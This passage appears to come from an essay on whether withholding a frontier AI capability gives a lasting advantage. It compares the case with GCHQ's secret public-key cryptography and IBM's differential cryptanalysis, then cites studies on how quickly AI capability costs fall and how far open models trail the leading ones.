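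GCHQ kept all this secret, but outside researchers soon made the same discoveries. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method essentially the same as Williamson's. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, and Cocks's method was a special case of it. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in 1997, when public-key cryptography already protected internet payments.

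The American researchers had no British product to study and, as far as anyone knows, no hint that GCHQ had succeeded. Keeping the methods secret still gave Britain a lead of less than four years in each. GCHQ seems to have made little use of that lead, partly because the calculations were too slow for the computers of the time. Secrecy also kept the idea from the people outside government who were most interested in developing it.

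Other secrets in cryptography have lasted longer. IBM researchers knew by 1974 of a powerful way to attack ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, and kept it secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Shamir published the technique in 1990, 16 years later. How long a secret lasts probably depends a lot on how many capable people work on the same problem. Very few civilians studied ciphers in the 1970s, whereas several of the world's richest companies now compete to build better AI.

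An AI monopolist has one advantage that GCHQ lacked. Any competent programmer could turn Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's idea into working software, but a developer that independently discovers how to train a better model must still obtain the chips to train it.

### How quickly a capability becomes cheap

A withheld capability may not stay valuable for long. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47 percent per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, for example, scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question, but less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents.

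*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in price, of five- to tenfold per year. Even at that rate, a capability that costs $1,000 to use today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. Both estimates measure the cost of performance on tests, which may not match the cost of doing a whole job.

Costs fall fastest when a capability is new, at first by a factor of 75 per year, but by a factor of less than five after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. At the initial rate, the price halves in a little over eight weeks, which is shorter than the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5. A company with close competitors can therefore lose much of the income from a model's high early prices if it delays release. A true monopolist would lose less because nobody else could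 push the price down.

Current prices also do little to deter distillation. The 4 billion tokens needed to distil a strong reasoning model would cost $500,000 at Mythos Preview's output price and $160,000 at Fable 5.2's. A developer with the money to train a large model can easily afford either.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that can run on a home computer's graphics chip were at most a year behind the leading models. If that still holds, a company that kept its best model private and stopped improving it could expect hobbyists to have a similarly capable model within about a year.
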